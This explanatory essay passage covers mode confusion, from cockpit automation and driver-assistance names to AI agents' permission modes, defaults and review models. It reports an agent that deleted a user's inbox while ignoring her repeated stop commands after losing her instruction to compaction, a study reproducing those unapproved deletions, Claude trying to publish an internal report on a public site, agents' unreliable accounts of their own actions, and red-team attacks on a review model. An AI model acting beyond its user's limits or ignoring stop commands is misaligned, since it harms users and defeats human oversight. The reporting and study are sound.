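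Many writers also count a wrong belief about what a mode does. The NASA paper *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, for instance, attributes mode problems to misidentifying the current mode, failing to grasp how it behaves, and failing to predict what comes next. With an AI assistant, a user could make any of these three mistakes:

| Mistake | Example | Would a clear display of the mode help? |
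|---|---|---|
| A slip by someone who knows the modes | She turned approval prompts off this morning and knows it, but types a hasty request as if the assistant would check with her | Perhaps, if it catches her eye |
| A wrong belief about which mode is on | She thinks prompts are on, but the app started in another mode | Yes |
| A wrong belief about what the mode does | She knows that Auto is on and thinks Auto asks before every payment | No, because she already knows which mode it is |

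The first two rows are examples of what Norman called mode errors. He classed them as slips because the person carries out her intention correctly and is mistaken only about the situation.

The user and the system both contribute to each of these mistakes. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of the book *Behind Human Error*, explains that a mode error requires both a person who loses track of the mode and a system that treats the same input differently depending on its mode.

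### Gaps in pilots' knowledge

An airliner's flight management system can follow a programmed route and control the plane's climb, descent and speed. It has many modes, which pilots select and combine. In an earlier survey of Boeing 757 pilots, about 55% of those with more than a year's experience on the plane agreed that its automation still surprised them. About 20% said they did not understand some of its modes and features.

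To learn what the surprises were, Sarter and Woods (1993) sent a questionnaire to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline and received 135 replies, which they reported to NASA in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*. The counts can't show how common each problem was, because so few pilots replied and those with an incident to report may have been more likely to do so. But the replies described specific events. In one, the plane stayed level when it should have started to descend, because the crew had not updated the cruising altitude in the computer after air traffic control changed it. When the pilots started the descent themselves, the computer made the plane dive at 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its planned path.

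Sarter and Woods then tested 20 pilots in a simulator on an hour-long flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown the 737-300 for an airline, and six were finishing their training on it. The researchers built the flight around situations the survey had shown to be troublesome, and questioned the pilots at quiet moments.

Most pilots did well on routine tasks such as changing the route or entering a holding pattern. They did much worse when asked how they would abandon a takeoff at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle (the system that sets engine power) pushes the throttles forward again after the pilot pulls them back, so the pilot has to disconnect it. Sixteen of the 20 left this step out. Three of them realized their mistake when asked about the autothrottle directly. Of the four who gave the right answer, one did not know why the step was necessary.

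Seven pilots knew no way to leave the automatic approach mode once the plane had locked on to the runway's guidance signals, and only three knew all three ways. Air traffic control might ask a pilot to leave the mode to avoid a collision, and the pilot would have no time to experiment.

These answers were mostly spoken, and some pilots said afterwards that they could have held the throttles back by hand. Sarter and Woods doubted this, because a pilot who does not expect the throttles to advance has no reason to hold them. The sample was also small, and the aircraft is now an old design. Still, the experiment shows that people can operate a system competently for years without understanding it. The pilots relied on a few familiar methods and seldom met the situations where these would fail. One remarked, "I never knew that I did not know this." Users' own reports may therefore be weak evidence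 that they understand a setting.

### Mode changes without a command

Twenty-eight of the survey reports concerned modes that had changed without a command from the pilot. Most often, the pilot had set a rate of climb or descent that was too steep for the plane to keep a safe speed. The autopilot then switched by itself to a mode that protects the speed, which could dramatically change the rate of climb or descent. In the simulator, 11 of the 20 pilots, including all six trainees, could not correctly say what would happen if they chose too steep a climb.

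A pilost who changes the mode by pressing a button can at least remember doing it. If the mode changes because the plane has reached an altitude or a speed limit, she has to know the rule, notice that its condition has been met, and find the new mode on a display, perhaps while talking to air traffic control. In a later paper, *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, Sarter and Woods describe this as the downside of flexibility. Each added mode gives operators another way to do the job, but also more to learn and track.

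People are especially likely to miss a change if the only sign of it is that something disappears. During the simulated landing, Sarter and Woods switched off the radio signal that guides the plane down to the runway. The related markings vanished from a display the pilots were looking at, and some pilots took several minutes to notice. Users face the same difficulty when an AI assistant stops asking for approval, since the only sign may be that no prompt appears.

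### Air Inter 148

On the evening of January 20, 1992, an Airbus A320 flying from Lyon to Strasbourg crashed into a mountain near Mont Sainte-Odile, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The French Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) records that the captain had flown 8,806 hours, 162 of them on the A320.

Pilots of the A320 could set a descent by vertical speed, in feet per minute, in one mode and by angle in another. They entered both on the same control panel, and the same digits could stand for either. A setting of 3.3 degrees would have made the plane that crashed near Strasbourg descend at about 800 feet per minute. In vertical-speed mode, the same two digits meant 3,300 feet per minute, which is how fast the plane descended, according to RVS's *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg*, a summary of the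 investigation. At that rate, it dropped the roughly 2,400 feet to the point of impact in less than a minute.

Nobody established exactly what the captain did. Adenot and Nehme list several hypotheses in *A320 Strasbourg 1992 Accident Analysis*. In one, he forgot to change from vertical speed to angle and then dialed 3.3, which would be a mode error. In another, he meant to stay in vertical-speed mode but dialed 3.3 out of habit, because he had worked out that angle while preparing for the approach. He would then have known which mode was on and made a slip. The plane would have descended identically in both cases, so the flight path alone can't be used to tell them apart.

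The Commission thought the crew had probably confused the two modes. It could not completely rule out an autopilot fault, but considered one very unlikely. In *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface*, a chapter of the same report, it also criticized the crew for failing to cross-check and monitor the automation. But it could not rule out more such lapses, however well airlines trained their pilots, and in its view the control's design seemed to encourage mix-ups. A crew who glanced at the displays could "absorb a wrong mental picture" of what the automation was doing. The Commission recommended showing the chosen value on the pilots' main display, in a form that could not be mistaken for a value in the other unit.

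Approval buttons can be similarly ambiguous. In Claude in Chrome, an approval covered either a whole plan or a single action, depending on the version of the side panel.

### Asiana 214

On July 6, 2013, a Boeing 777 struck a seawall while landing at San Francisco, and three of its 291 passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board describes the accident in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014).

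Five nautical miles from the runway, the plane was well above its intended path. The pilot flying wanted to descend faster and chose an autopilot mode called "flight level change speed". The selected altitude was above the plane, so the autopilot began to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. The NTSB explains that this switched the autothrottle to a mode called HOLD, which does not control airspeed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change.

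Boeing created HOLD so that pilots could briefly adjust the thrust without disengaging the autothrottle, which they had to do on older models, according to Roger Cox, a senior air safety investigator at the NTSB. With HOLD, the autothrottle gives up control when the pilot moves the levers. This is convenient for pilots who know about it, but a pilot who doesn't will unknowingly switch off a protection he is relying on when he moves them.

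GBH's *NTSB* (2014), a news report on the findings, includes the argument that the crew reasonably believed the autothrottle would keep the plane fast enough to land safely. The airline said Boeing should have designed the autothrottle to maintain speed even in HOLD mode. The NTSB attributed the crash mainly to the crew. In its statement of probable cause, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, it said they mismanaged the descent, unintentionally deactivated the speed control, failed to monitor the airspeed, and took too long to abandon the landing. But it also found that inadequate descriptions of these systems in Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had "increased the likelihood of mode error".

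The Asiana pilots could have caught the problem without knowing anything about HOLD, because the airspeed was on their instruments. The Air Inter crew could likewise have noticed how fast they were descending. An agent's user has fewer such chances, because a payment or an email has usually gone out by the time it appears in a bank statement or a sent folder.

### Comparing two state diagrams

Designers can look for such traps before anyone uses the product. A state diagram lists the states a system can be in and the events that move it from one to another. Designers can draw a user's beliefs about the system in the same form, usually with fewer states. They then run both diagrams on the same events and look for a sequence after which the two conflict.

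Rushby illustrates this with an incident from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulators. A captain had to climb to 5,000 feet and stay there. He set this altitude on the panel, which armed a "capture" function that would level the plane off. As the plane neared 5,000 feet, the autopilot automatically entered a mode for leveling off smoothly and disarmed the capture function. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb. This took the autopilot out of the leveling-off mode, and because the capture function was already disarmed, nothing stopped the climb at 5,000 feet. The plane leveled off at about 5,500 feet, after the captain intervened.

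The captain said, "Oops, it didn't arm," but it had armed and then disarmed. The only sign of the plane's vulnerable state was that a small window on the display had gone from "ALT" to blank.

Rushby describes the autopilot with two variables, the current climb mode and whether capture is armed. For the pilot he assumes a simpler belief, that capture stays armed until the plane reaches the chosen altitude or the pilot turns it off. The two descriptions agree as long as the following holds:

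pilot believes capture is on = capture is armed, or the plane is in leveling-off mode

A program called Murφ then tries the possible events in every order, checks this condition each time, and finds sequences that break it. In one, which follows directly from Rushby's rules, the pilot arms capture, the plane comes near the altitude, and the pilot chooses a new climb mode. Capture is now off, but the pilot still believes it is on.

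Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann developed a similar method at about the same time. They look for states in which the user is wrong about the current mode. They also look for two kinds of mismatch that can exist before anything has gone wrong: changes the machine can make that are missing from the user's model, and changes the user expects that the machine will not make.

A test pilot can fly only a small share of the possible sequences. The program covers all of them, but for a simplified machine and an assumed user. Rushby acknowledges that nobody can observe an operator's mental model directly, and suggests taking plausible ones from training materials or specialists. He also leaves out physical limits, so some of the sequences the program finds may be impossible in flight. *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, by Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, reviews later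 work that uses mathematical proof to look for such failures. Even a proof establishes only what would happen to a user with the beliefs the analyst wrote down. Finding out how many real users hold those beliefs requires interviews or experiments.

### A worked example with an agent

Suppose the assistant arranging dinner with Sam has a switch with two positions, "ask" and "don't ask". Its user believes that it always either asks before it pays or doesn't, depending on what she last told it to do.

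In this invented example, a second model also reviews the assistant's actions when the switch is on "don't ask". After it refuses three in a row, the software goes back to asking the user. If she taps "always allow" on a payment prompt, the software makes later payments in that session without asking her. A new session starts without this permission, but reopening the old session restores it. Real products have had rules much like these, though not necessarily in this combination.

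Whether the assistant asks before a payment therefore depends on three things:

asks = (switch on "ask", or repeated refusals) and no payment permission in this session

The table follows both diagrams through a week.

| Event | Will the software ask before a payment? | What the user believes |
|---|---|---|
| Monday: she sets the switch to "don't ask" and requests the dinner | No | It does not ask |
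| The second model refuses three actions in a row | **Yes** | **It does not ask** |
| A prompt appears for a $40 deposit, and she taps "always allow" | No | It does not ask |
| Tuesday: she opens a new session and sets the switch to "ask" | Yes | It asks |
| The assistant asks before buying a cinema ticket, and she approves | Yes | It asks |
| Friday: she reopens Monday's session to request a larger table | **No** | **It asks** |
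| The assistant finds another restaurant and pays a $60 deposit | No | It asks, until she sees the charge |

The diagrams differ twice. On Monday, the assistant asks for approval when she doesn't expect it to, which is a nuisance, but she finds out at once because a prompt appears on the screen. On Friday, it acts without asking when she expects it to ask, and she finds out only when she sees the charge.

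Monday's harmless surprise also led to the harmful one. She tapped "always allow" to get rid of a prompt she thought should not have appeared. She believed this only put things back as they were, but it created a permission that stayed in effect after the switch was moved. By Friday she also had some evidence for her belief, because the assistant had asked about the cinema ticket. But that session didn't have the permission, so the test could not have revealed the problem.

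She did not forget anything or press the wrong button. She could even have checked the switch on Friday and found it on "ask". Making the switch's position more prominent would not have helped her, because the switch was only one of the three things that mattered.

A designer could change the software so that moving the switch to "ask" also cancels permissions stored in old sessions. Under this rule, the same sequence ends with a prompt on Friday. Monday's disagreement remains, and the designer would have to decide whether a message explaining the sudden prompts is enough. The new rule might also annoy people who want to keep an old permission, so the designer can use the comparison to find a disagreement but not to decide which side should change.

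### How far the comparison with pilots holds

Consumers have less help than pilots in keeping track of modes. Air Inter's A320 training included 55 hours studying the aircraft's systems and 76 hours in simulators, and the Commission thought the program was among the best in the world. A person who installs an AI assistant may get only a welcome screen as training. Pilots also watch their instruments throughout a landing, with a colleague whose job includes checking, while people delegate a dinner booking so they can do something else in the meantime.

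Like cockpits, some agents display the name of the active mode. Claude Code, for example, has a mode indicator or selector in some versions, and developers can change the mode during a session. But even developers may have to work out which mode they start in. According to Anthropic, terminal sessions start in auto mode in recent versions, whereas in earlier versions the starting mode depended on the user's subscription plan. A developer who has never chosen a starting mode could therefore update the program and find that the next session requires fewer approvals. Anyone who checks the configuration might also be misled, because the value "default" refers to Manual mode, which is no longer the usual default.

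In other ways, consumers are better off than pilots. Their products have fewer modes than an airliner, and they rarely have to react within seconds. Many of an agent's mistakes are also easy to correct, and an agent can stop and wait when the right action is unclear, which a plane in the air cannot do. A user can also ask the assistant whether it will check with her before paying, although Muse's unreliable accounts of its own behavior suggest that she shouldn't count on the answer.

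The cockpit research is better evidence of why people misunderstand modes than of how often they do. Changes that users did not command, one control with two meanings, and protections that lapse without a clear signal misled trained professionals, and there is no obvious reason they would mislead untrained people less. But the share of pilots who misunderstood the autothrottle does not show how many people misunderstand an app.

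The experiments with ordinary users by Yan and by Zhang and colleagues did not measure mode confusion directly. Each participant had the same arrangement throughout, so nobody could lose track of a mode change. Yan's collection of complaints, mostly from developers, includes cases of mode confusion, such as the "demo mode" that disabled a user's permissions, but it leaves out users who never noticed they were confused. Researchers could measure mode confusion directly by questioning people during a task, as Sarter and Woods did with pilots. They could ask which mode is on and whether the next payment will bring up a prompt, then compare the answers with what the software does.

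## What names and defaults lead people to believe

Users often have an idea of who is checking an agent before they look at any mode indicator, and they may get it from the feature's name or default setting. The best evidence on names comes from cars with partial automation, which steer and control their own speed but need a driver to watch the road at all times. The driver supervises software that acts without asking, as an agent's user may have to.

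### Five names for similar systems

*What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports a 2018 telephone survey that tested what drivers infer from the name of a driving automation system. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,005 drivers. Each driver was asked about two names picked at random from five: Tesla's Autopilot, Cadillac's Super Cruise, Nissan's ProPilot Assist, BMW's Driving Assistant Plus, and Traffic Jam Assist, a name used by Audi and Acura. Interviewers asked only which behaviors would be safe while the system was on, and did not mention the brands or explain the systems.

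According to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), 48% of people asked about Autopilot thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or less for the other system names. Six percent thought they could safely nap with Autopilot on, compared with 3% for the other names. For every behavior in the survey, the share of people who thought it was safe was highest for Autopilot.

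Each person heard names chosen at random, so the gap is hard to explain by differences between the people. Their answers also contradicted how the systems were designed. Cadillac built Super Cruise to let drivers take their hands off the wheel for long periods, while Tesla told drivers to keep their hands on it.

A milder name would not have removed the problem, because as many as a third of respondents thought hands-free driving was safe with one of the other systems. Few respondents had driven a car with partial automation. Owners can also learn from the manual, the dashboard and the car's warnings, so the name may matter less to them.

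### From a name to a crash

Critics argue that names like Autopilot cause crashes in three steps: the name makes people expect too much of the car, these expectations lead them to misuse it, and the misuse causes crashes. Teoh's survey is good experimental evidence for the first step, at least for people who know nothing else about the system.

There is also experimental evidence that expectations change driving, although it does not isolate the effect of the name. For the AAA Foundation's *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020), Singer and Jenness trained 90 drivers who had never used partial automation. Half learned about "AutonoDrive", in training that emphasized the system's abilities and convenience. The others learned about "DriveAssist", in training that emphasized its limits and the driver's responsibility. Both names referred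 to Super Cruise, and both versions of the training were accurate and included the important safety information. Each participant then drove about 31 miles on a highway with a researcher in the passenger seat.

People in the AutonoDrive group were more likely to believe the system would respond to a construction worker standing in the road, even though their training materials said it could not. They kept their hands off the wheel and their feet away from the pedals for longer. When the system unexpectedly switched off, they were also more likely to take at least five seconds to respond, during which a car at 60 mph travels 440 feet.

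Many of the differences in what the two groups believed persisted after the drive, and some grew. But the researchers changed both the name and the emphasis of the training, so either could have caused the differences. Super Cruise allows hands-free driving, so that was not misuse in itself, and the slow responses are stronger evidence of harm.

Evidence about regular users comes mostly from surveys of people who had chosen their own cars. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) surveyed about 600 owners who routinely used Super Cruise, Autopilot or ProPILOT Assist, about 200 for each system. Among Super Cruise users, 53% said they were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, compared with 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users.

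If the name were the main cause, Autopilot owners should have been the most likely to hold dangerous beliefs, but they weren't. IIHS suggests that design and marketing contributed. Television commercials for Super Cruise, for example, showed drivers clapping along to a song. The owners also differed in sex and age, with most Super Cruise owners over 50 and a quarter of Autopilot owners under 35. The survey therefore shows that many owners had dangerous beliefs, but it can't show how much the names contributed to them.

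The way a car handles steering may also matter. Some systems stay on when the driver makes a small steering correction, while others switch off or pause. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports that most owners believed their own car's system stayed on, whether or not it did. Owners whose systems did stay on were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. But the owners had chosen their cars, which may explain some of the difference, and they were predicting their behavior rather than reporting it.

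Some surveys found careless drivers, but in *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars*, users said they monitored their car's performance most of the time and rarely texted, slept or watched videos. They may have overstated how careful they were, but they still reported doing more secondary activities with the automation on.

No experiment has tested the third premise, that this behavior causes crashes, for ethical reasons. Crash investigations provide the most direct evidence. In March 2019, a Tesla went under a tractor-trailer in Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Investigators found that Autopilot was on and that the car had not detected the driver's hands on the wheel. These findings make it plausible that inattention contributed, but they don't show what the driver believed about Autopilot or whether its name played a role.

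Crash statistics are also inconclusive. IIHS (2024) found little evidence in crash records and insurance data that partial automation prevents collisions. Misuse could be canceling out a safety benefit, or the technology may not have one. The clearest data came from BMW and Nissan cars, not Teslas.

### Drivers on real roads

Drivers also make mistakes that a better name would probably not prevent. In *Is partially automated driving, a bad idea?*, Banks, Eriksson and colleagues analyzed videos of 12 people driving a Tesla with Autopilot on English roads for about 40 minutes each. The researchers had reminded the drivers that they were responsible for driving safely in every mode. Eleven still kept their hands off the wheel for a full minute at least once, which triggered a warning. These episodes totaled about 22 minutes in roughly eight hours of driving.

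Four drivers thought Autopilot was on when it was off, one of them twice. One driver wanted to see whether the car would leave the highway by itself, and kept both hands just above the wheel in case it went wrong. A slight touch of the wheel switched Autopilot off without the driver noticing. When the car failed to take the exit, the driver took hold of the wheel and said, "Don't worry, I had a handle on it." The drives were part of another study in which researchers told people when to hand over and take back control, so this confusion may be more or less common in ordinary use.

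Drivers can be wrong about whether automation is on, even with a passenger in the car or a warning sound. In *Group trust dynamics during a risky driving experience*, an experimenter asked a Tesla driver to turn Autopilot back on, and the driver replied, "I thought it was on." *Driver trust & mode confusion in an on-road study* (2020) observed 21 drivers on a public highway. *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?* (Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson, 2025) summarizes that study as finding that drivers often noticed a change of mode from the car's speed instead of its display, and that they missed an accidental deactivation that came with a sound.

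Kim and colleagues studied what happens when one car has two kinds of automation. Sixteen people drove a modified Volvo in Gothenburg in 2022. The car had a supervised mode, in which they had to keep their hands on the wheel, and an unsupervised mode, in which they could let go. In the unsupervised mode, a researcher hidden in the back seat was really driving.

Five of the 16 people took their hands off the wheel in the supervised mode. Some of them may have mistaken it for the unsupervised mode, but others kept their hands near the wheel and seemed to be testing the car. Three people kept their hands on the wheel in the unsupervised mode, and one said, "I am trying to figure out the difference between the two different systems." Another three did not know which mode they were in after the car asked them to take over. Two of them expected it to return to the supervised mode, but it had switched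 to fully manual driving. All three were confused only the first time this happened, which suggests that some mistakes disappear quickly with practice.

The sample was small, and none of the participants had used the car in daily life. But they still made some mistakes even though the researchers had accurately explained both modes shortly beforehand and made the difference in supervision clear.

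Some owners don't know which features their cars have. In *Do I have it?*, Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,487 US owners of recent cars that a catalogue listed as having adaptive cruise control and lane keeping assistance as standard. Of these owners, 17.1% wrongly believed their car lacked adaptive cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed to the traffic ahead, and 29.4% wrongly believed it lacked lane keeping assistance. Because every car in the study had both features, the survey could not measure how often owners make the opposite and perhaps more dangerous mistake of relying on a feature their car lacks. Owners who were correct and confident tended to have used the feature or had a dealer explain it.

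### California's case against "Autopilot"

In November 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) accused Tesla of misleading advertising over the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and over a sentence on Tesla's website about trips that would need no action from the person in the driver's seat. Such an accusation mainly depends on what the marketing led people to believe, so the DMV did not have to prove that a name had caused any crashes.

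After a hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge sided with the California DMV and proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and sales licenses for 30 days. According to the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the agency accepted the judge's findings in December but reduced the penalty. It put the manufacturing suspension permanently on hold and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" or have its sales license suspended.

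According to Electrek's *FSD false advertising case*, the judge found the name "Full Self-Driving" "unambiguously false" and "Autopilot" ambiguous in a way that could mislead a reasonable person into thinking the car did not need constant attention. Tesla had long maintained that "Autopilot" referred to airplane autopilots, which still require a pilot. The accidents at Strasbourg and San Francisco showed that this is true of airplanes, but many car buyers evidently understand the word differently.

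In 2023, Tesla replied that the DMV had known about the names for years and implicitly approved them, and that the case violated its right to free speech (Los Angeles Times, *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations*, 2023). After the decision, it said that "not one single customer came forward" with a problem (Insurance Journal, *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold*, 2025).

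The lack of complaints is weak evidence that nobody was misled, because drivers who misunderstand a system have no reason to complain until something goes wrong. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling* reports that Tesla's expert presented a poll in which the names had at least partly confused about a third of buyers. The article is openly hostile to Tesla, but Tesla had commissioned the poll.

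California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed on February 17 that Tesla had avoided the suspension by no longer using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". But it also asked a Los Angeles court to throw out the DMV's order, which it said "wrongfully and baselessly" labels it a false advertiser (Konnath, 2026, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*). Tesla argues that the DMV never proved consumers were confused about whether the cars needed a human at the wheel.

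A product's name may matter more than the text around it because nearly every buyer sees the name. In a separate case, a federal appeals court ruled in October 2026 that buyers could not sue Tesla as a class over a statement about its cars' hardware. Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports that there was no proof they had all seen the statement on Tesla's website.

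### What agents' labels tell the user

A buyer can infer from the word "Supervised" that somebody has to watch the car, and that can only be the driver. But the user, a second model or a fixed rule may check an AI agent's actions, or there may be no check at all. Few current labels make clear which of these applies.

| Label | Who checks an action | What a user can't tell from the words |
|---|---|---|
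| "Auto" (Claude) | Usually a second model | Whether the actions are automatic, or the checking |
| "Auto-review" (Codex) | A second model | What the review looks for |
| "Approve for me" (Kiro) | The user's own rules, then a second model for the rest | That the model can also refuse an action or ask her |
| "trust-all-tools" (Kiro) | Neither the user nor a second model | That approval prompts will stop |
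| "dangerously skip permissions" (Claude Code) | Neither the user nor a second model | What the danger is |

"Auto-review" is the clearest of these because it at least includes the word "review". "Auto" could equally describe an agent that acts with no checks. The drivers' answers about "Autopilot" suggest that some people would read it that way, but Teoh's survey compared whole names, so it can't show the effect of "auto" alone.

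The name "Approve for me" makes clear that something other than the user decides. A second model usually reviews only a fraction of the agent's actions, though the user may think it reviews all of them. Giri and Raina report that in a week of internal use at Amazon, permission rules handled around 70% of Kiro's actions without the second model. If the user has written a rule that allows payments, the second model will not review them.

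The name "Trust all tools" directs the user's attention to the tools, but the user is agreeing to trust the agent's judgment about when and how to use them. A tool for sending email can be trustworthy while the agent using it writes to the wrong person.

"Dangerously skip permissions" is the only label in the table that warns the user. In Claude's consumer apps, the corresponding mode is called "Skip". Many Claude Code sessions start with permissions bypassed despite the warning. The word "dangerously" may still have deterred many people, but nobody has published figures for the same option under a milder name for comparison.

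Developers can also remove most checks with a rule that looks narrow. The rule "python:*" appears to allow only Python programs, but a Python program can run almost any other command. According to Anthropic, about 43% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had a rule like this in June 2026.

No published experiment appears to have shown people these labels and asked who checks the agent's actions. Yan's participants read an explanation of each choice before making it, so their answers don't show what they would have understood from a name alone. The evidence that names mislead people therefore comes from research on cars, and applying it to agents is a reasonable inference.

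### Why a default can look like advice

Many users never choose among these labels because they keep the default setting. They may not know the setting exists, or may not think changing it is worth the trouble. Users who notice the default may also take it as a recommendation. The company knows its product much better than they do and has seen how many other people use it, so they may assume the company picked the option that suits most people.

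A user may assume that a company chose a default setting because it suits most people. This is often sensible, but it can mislead her if the company had other reasons for its choice or if her situation is unusual. A default that suits someone who mainly asks for summaries may not suit someone whose assistant can pay restaurants.

In the experiment by Utz and colleagues, many more visitors accepted cookies when the boxes on the notice were already ticked. Some may have taken the ticks as advice, but others probably just wanted the notice to disappear, and the acceptance rates can't show which visitors had which reason.

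Defaults are also an unreliable guide to what is safe. Amazon and Anthropic reported nearly identical approval rates for their coding agents, and both now offer automatic review. Anthropic made it the default in Claude Code, while Amazon left it off by default in Kiro. A user who reads defaults as advice would get opposite recommendations from the two products. Amazon may have had reasons other than safety, since in November 2026 the feature was new, was available only to paid users in two regions, and used up part of their plan.

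### The change of default in August 2026

On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans would start in auto mode. The change began a week later, and its effect on developers depended on what they had set beforehand.

| Developer's situation | What the change meant |
|---|---|
| On one of these plans, with no default mode set | A notice in the product, and new sessions start in auto mode |
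| Had set a different default | Possibly a single prompt asking whether to switch |
| Had pinned a default, or the team's administrator had set one | No change |
| On an Enterprise plan, or using Claude through the API or a cloud platform | Automatic review stayed optional, but Anthropic planned to make it the default there too |

Anthropic mainly argued that automatic review catches more dangerous commands than people do, and supported this with its trial of paid testers. It also hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to attack the second model with synthetic examples of harmful behavior. After Anthropic strengthened the model, the model missed 7% of attacks, down from 12%. Anthropic had never seen some of the attacks in that test, so the improvement did not come only from fixing known examples. The attacks were deliberately extreme, so 7% is not an estimate of how often the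 model fails in normal use.

Anthropic also described cases from its own offices. In one, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead. The automatic review blocked this and asked the user what to do.

Anthropic also had commercial reasons for the default. Auto mode lets its models work for hours without interruption, and Anthropic says that business customers who adopted it complete about 25% more pull requests, which are packages of code changes submitted for review. These customers chose to adopt it, so they may already have differed from the others. A commercial motive doesn't make the safety evidence wrong, but it means users shouldn't assume Anthropic chose the default only to protect them.

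One objection is that the change mostly reached people who had never formed a view. Developers who hadn't set a default might have valued the prompts and seen no reason to touch the setting, or might never have thought about it. Anthropic changed the setting for both. But developers who had deliberately made bypassing permissions their default were at most asked about switching, although automatic review would have given them a check they didn't have.

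Like any default, the old one applied to people with no view on the setting, and most of them probably approved its prompts without much thought. If the trial's results are even roughly right, many of the developers Anthropic switched are now better protected. Those who read every prompt carefully may be worse off, and they are the most likely to be relying on the prompts. Anyone who misses the notice and still expects to be asked may not learn of the change until the agent has acted.

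Anthropic could instead have made everyone choose, as Yan did with the participants who wrote their own rules. Those participants mostly chose "ask" and then approved most of the overreach, so making people choose does not guarantee better protection. But they might have chosen differently if their automatic option had been backed by a second model.

The case for the change is weaker for ordinary consumers. Anthropic says the data behind the August decision is specifically about Claude Code, and people who use Claude for email and shopping may be better or worse than the testers at spotting a bad action. When Anthropic extended the default to most Claude apps in October, it did explain that an automated check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, which is much clearer than the label "Auto".

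Anthropic also advises developers to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems (the live software their customers use), even when auto mode is on. The October update gives no similar advice about a consumer's payments or messages.

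## Instructions, enforced limits and stopping an agent

A user who dislikes her assistant's default can tell it, "Don't pay for anything without asking me," or she can set payments to "ask" in a menu. If she tells it, the assistant will probably reply that it understands, and it may do as she asked for months. The two limits may produce the same behavior until something unusual happens.

### Words and code

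Her sentence is a verbal limit. The model reads it along with Sam's messages, restaurant web pages and the results of earlier actions when choosing its next action. The model usually follows the sentence, but it may misread it, give more weight to something else, or no longer have it. A menu setting can be an enforced limit, a fixed rule that applies whatever text the model has and however it interprets that text.

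Enforced limits fail too, usually because the agent can get the same result in a way the rule doesn't cover. Code can enforce only limits that someone can express as a precise rule, and settings menus have no option for "don't book anywhere Sam would find too noisy". Users therefore still need to state some limits in words. Automatic review may catch some violations of these, but it also depends on a model's interpretation of the text.

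A chat interface makes instructions and enforced limits look alike. The user types everything into one box, and the assistant can reply "Understood, I'll ask first" whether it changed a setting, saved a note for itself or only wrote that reply. The instruction also stays visible in the chat history even if the model no longer receives it.

### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, watched an open-source agent called OpenClaw delete her email and couldn't stop it from her phone (her posts are reproduced in Willison, 2026). She ran the agent on a Mac mini and instructed it through a messaging app. She had asked it to check an inbox and suggest what it would archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to."

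Yue's instruction had worked for weeks in a test inbox, according to Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*. Yue's real inbox was much larger. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, which has to hold the conversation and everything the agent has read. When the window fills up, the software replaces older material with a summary, a step called compaction. Yue wrote that her real inbox triggered compaction and that the agent lost her instruction in the process.

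Her screenshot shows the agent running commands to trash every email older than February 15 that was not on a list to keep. At 6:00 p.m. she asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but it carried on. She ran to the Mac mini. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that she shut down the processes there. Goldman writes that the agent deleted her entire inbox, while Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

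Yue called it a "rookie mistake". In *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, Ahmed (2026) asks what hope everyone else has if someone in Yue's job has this trouble. But Yue's expertise may have mattered less than it seems, because nothing in the chat would have shown her that the instruction was gone.

### Testing her explanation

Yue's explanation is plausible, but she had asked the agent what went wrong, and agents' accounts of their own behavior are unreliable. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation by re-creating the task. They gave an agent tools to list, read and delete emails, asked it for suggestions, and told it not to act until the user said so. After compaction, they sent a scripted message, such as "continue", that told the agent to go on but did not authorize any deletions.

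The agent deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions before compaction, but deleted emails without approval in 30 afterwards. The paper also gives figures for the sessions where the summary kept the limit.

| Summary after compaction | Sessions | Sessions with unapproved deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the limit | 25 | 2 |
| Lost the limit | 75 | 28 |
| Total | 100 | 30 |

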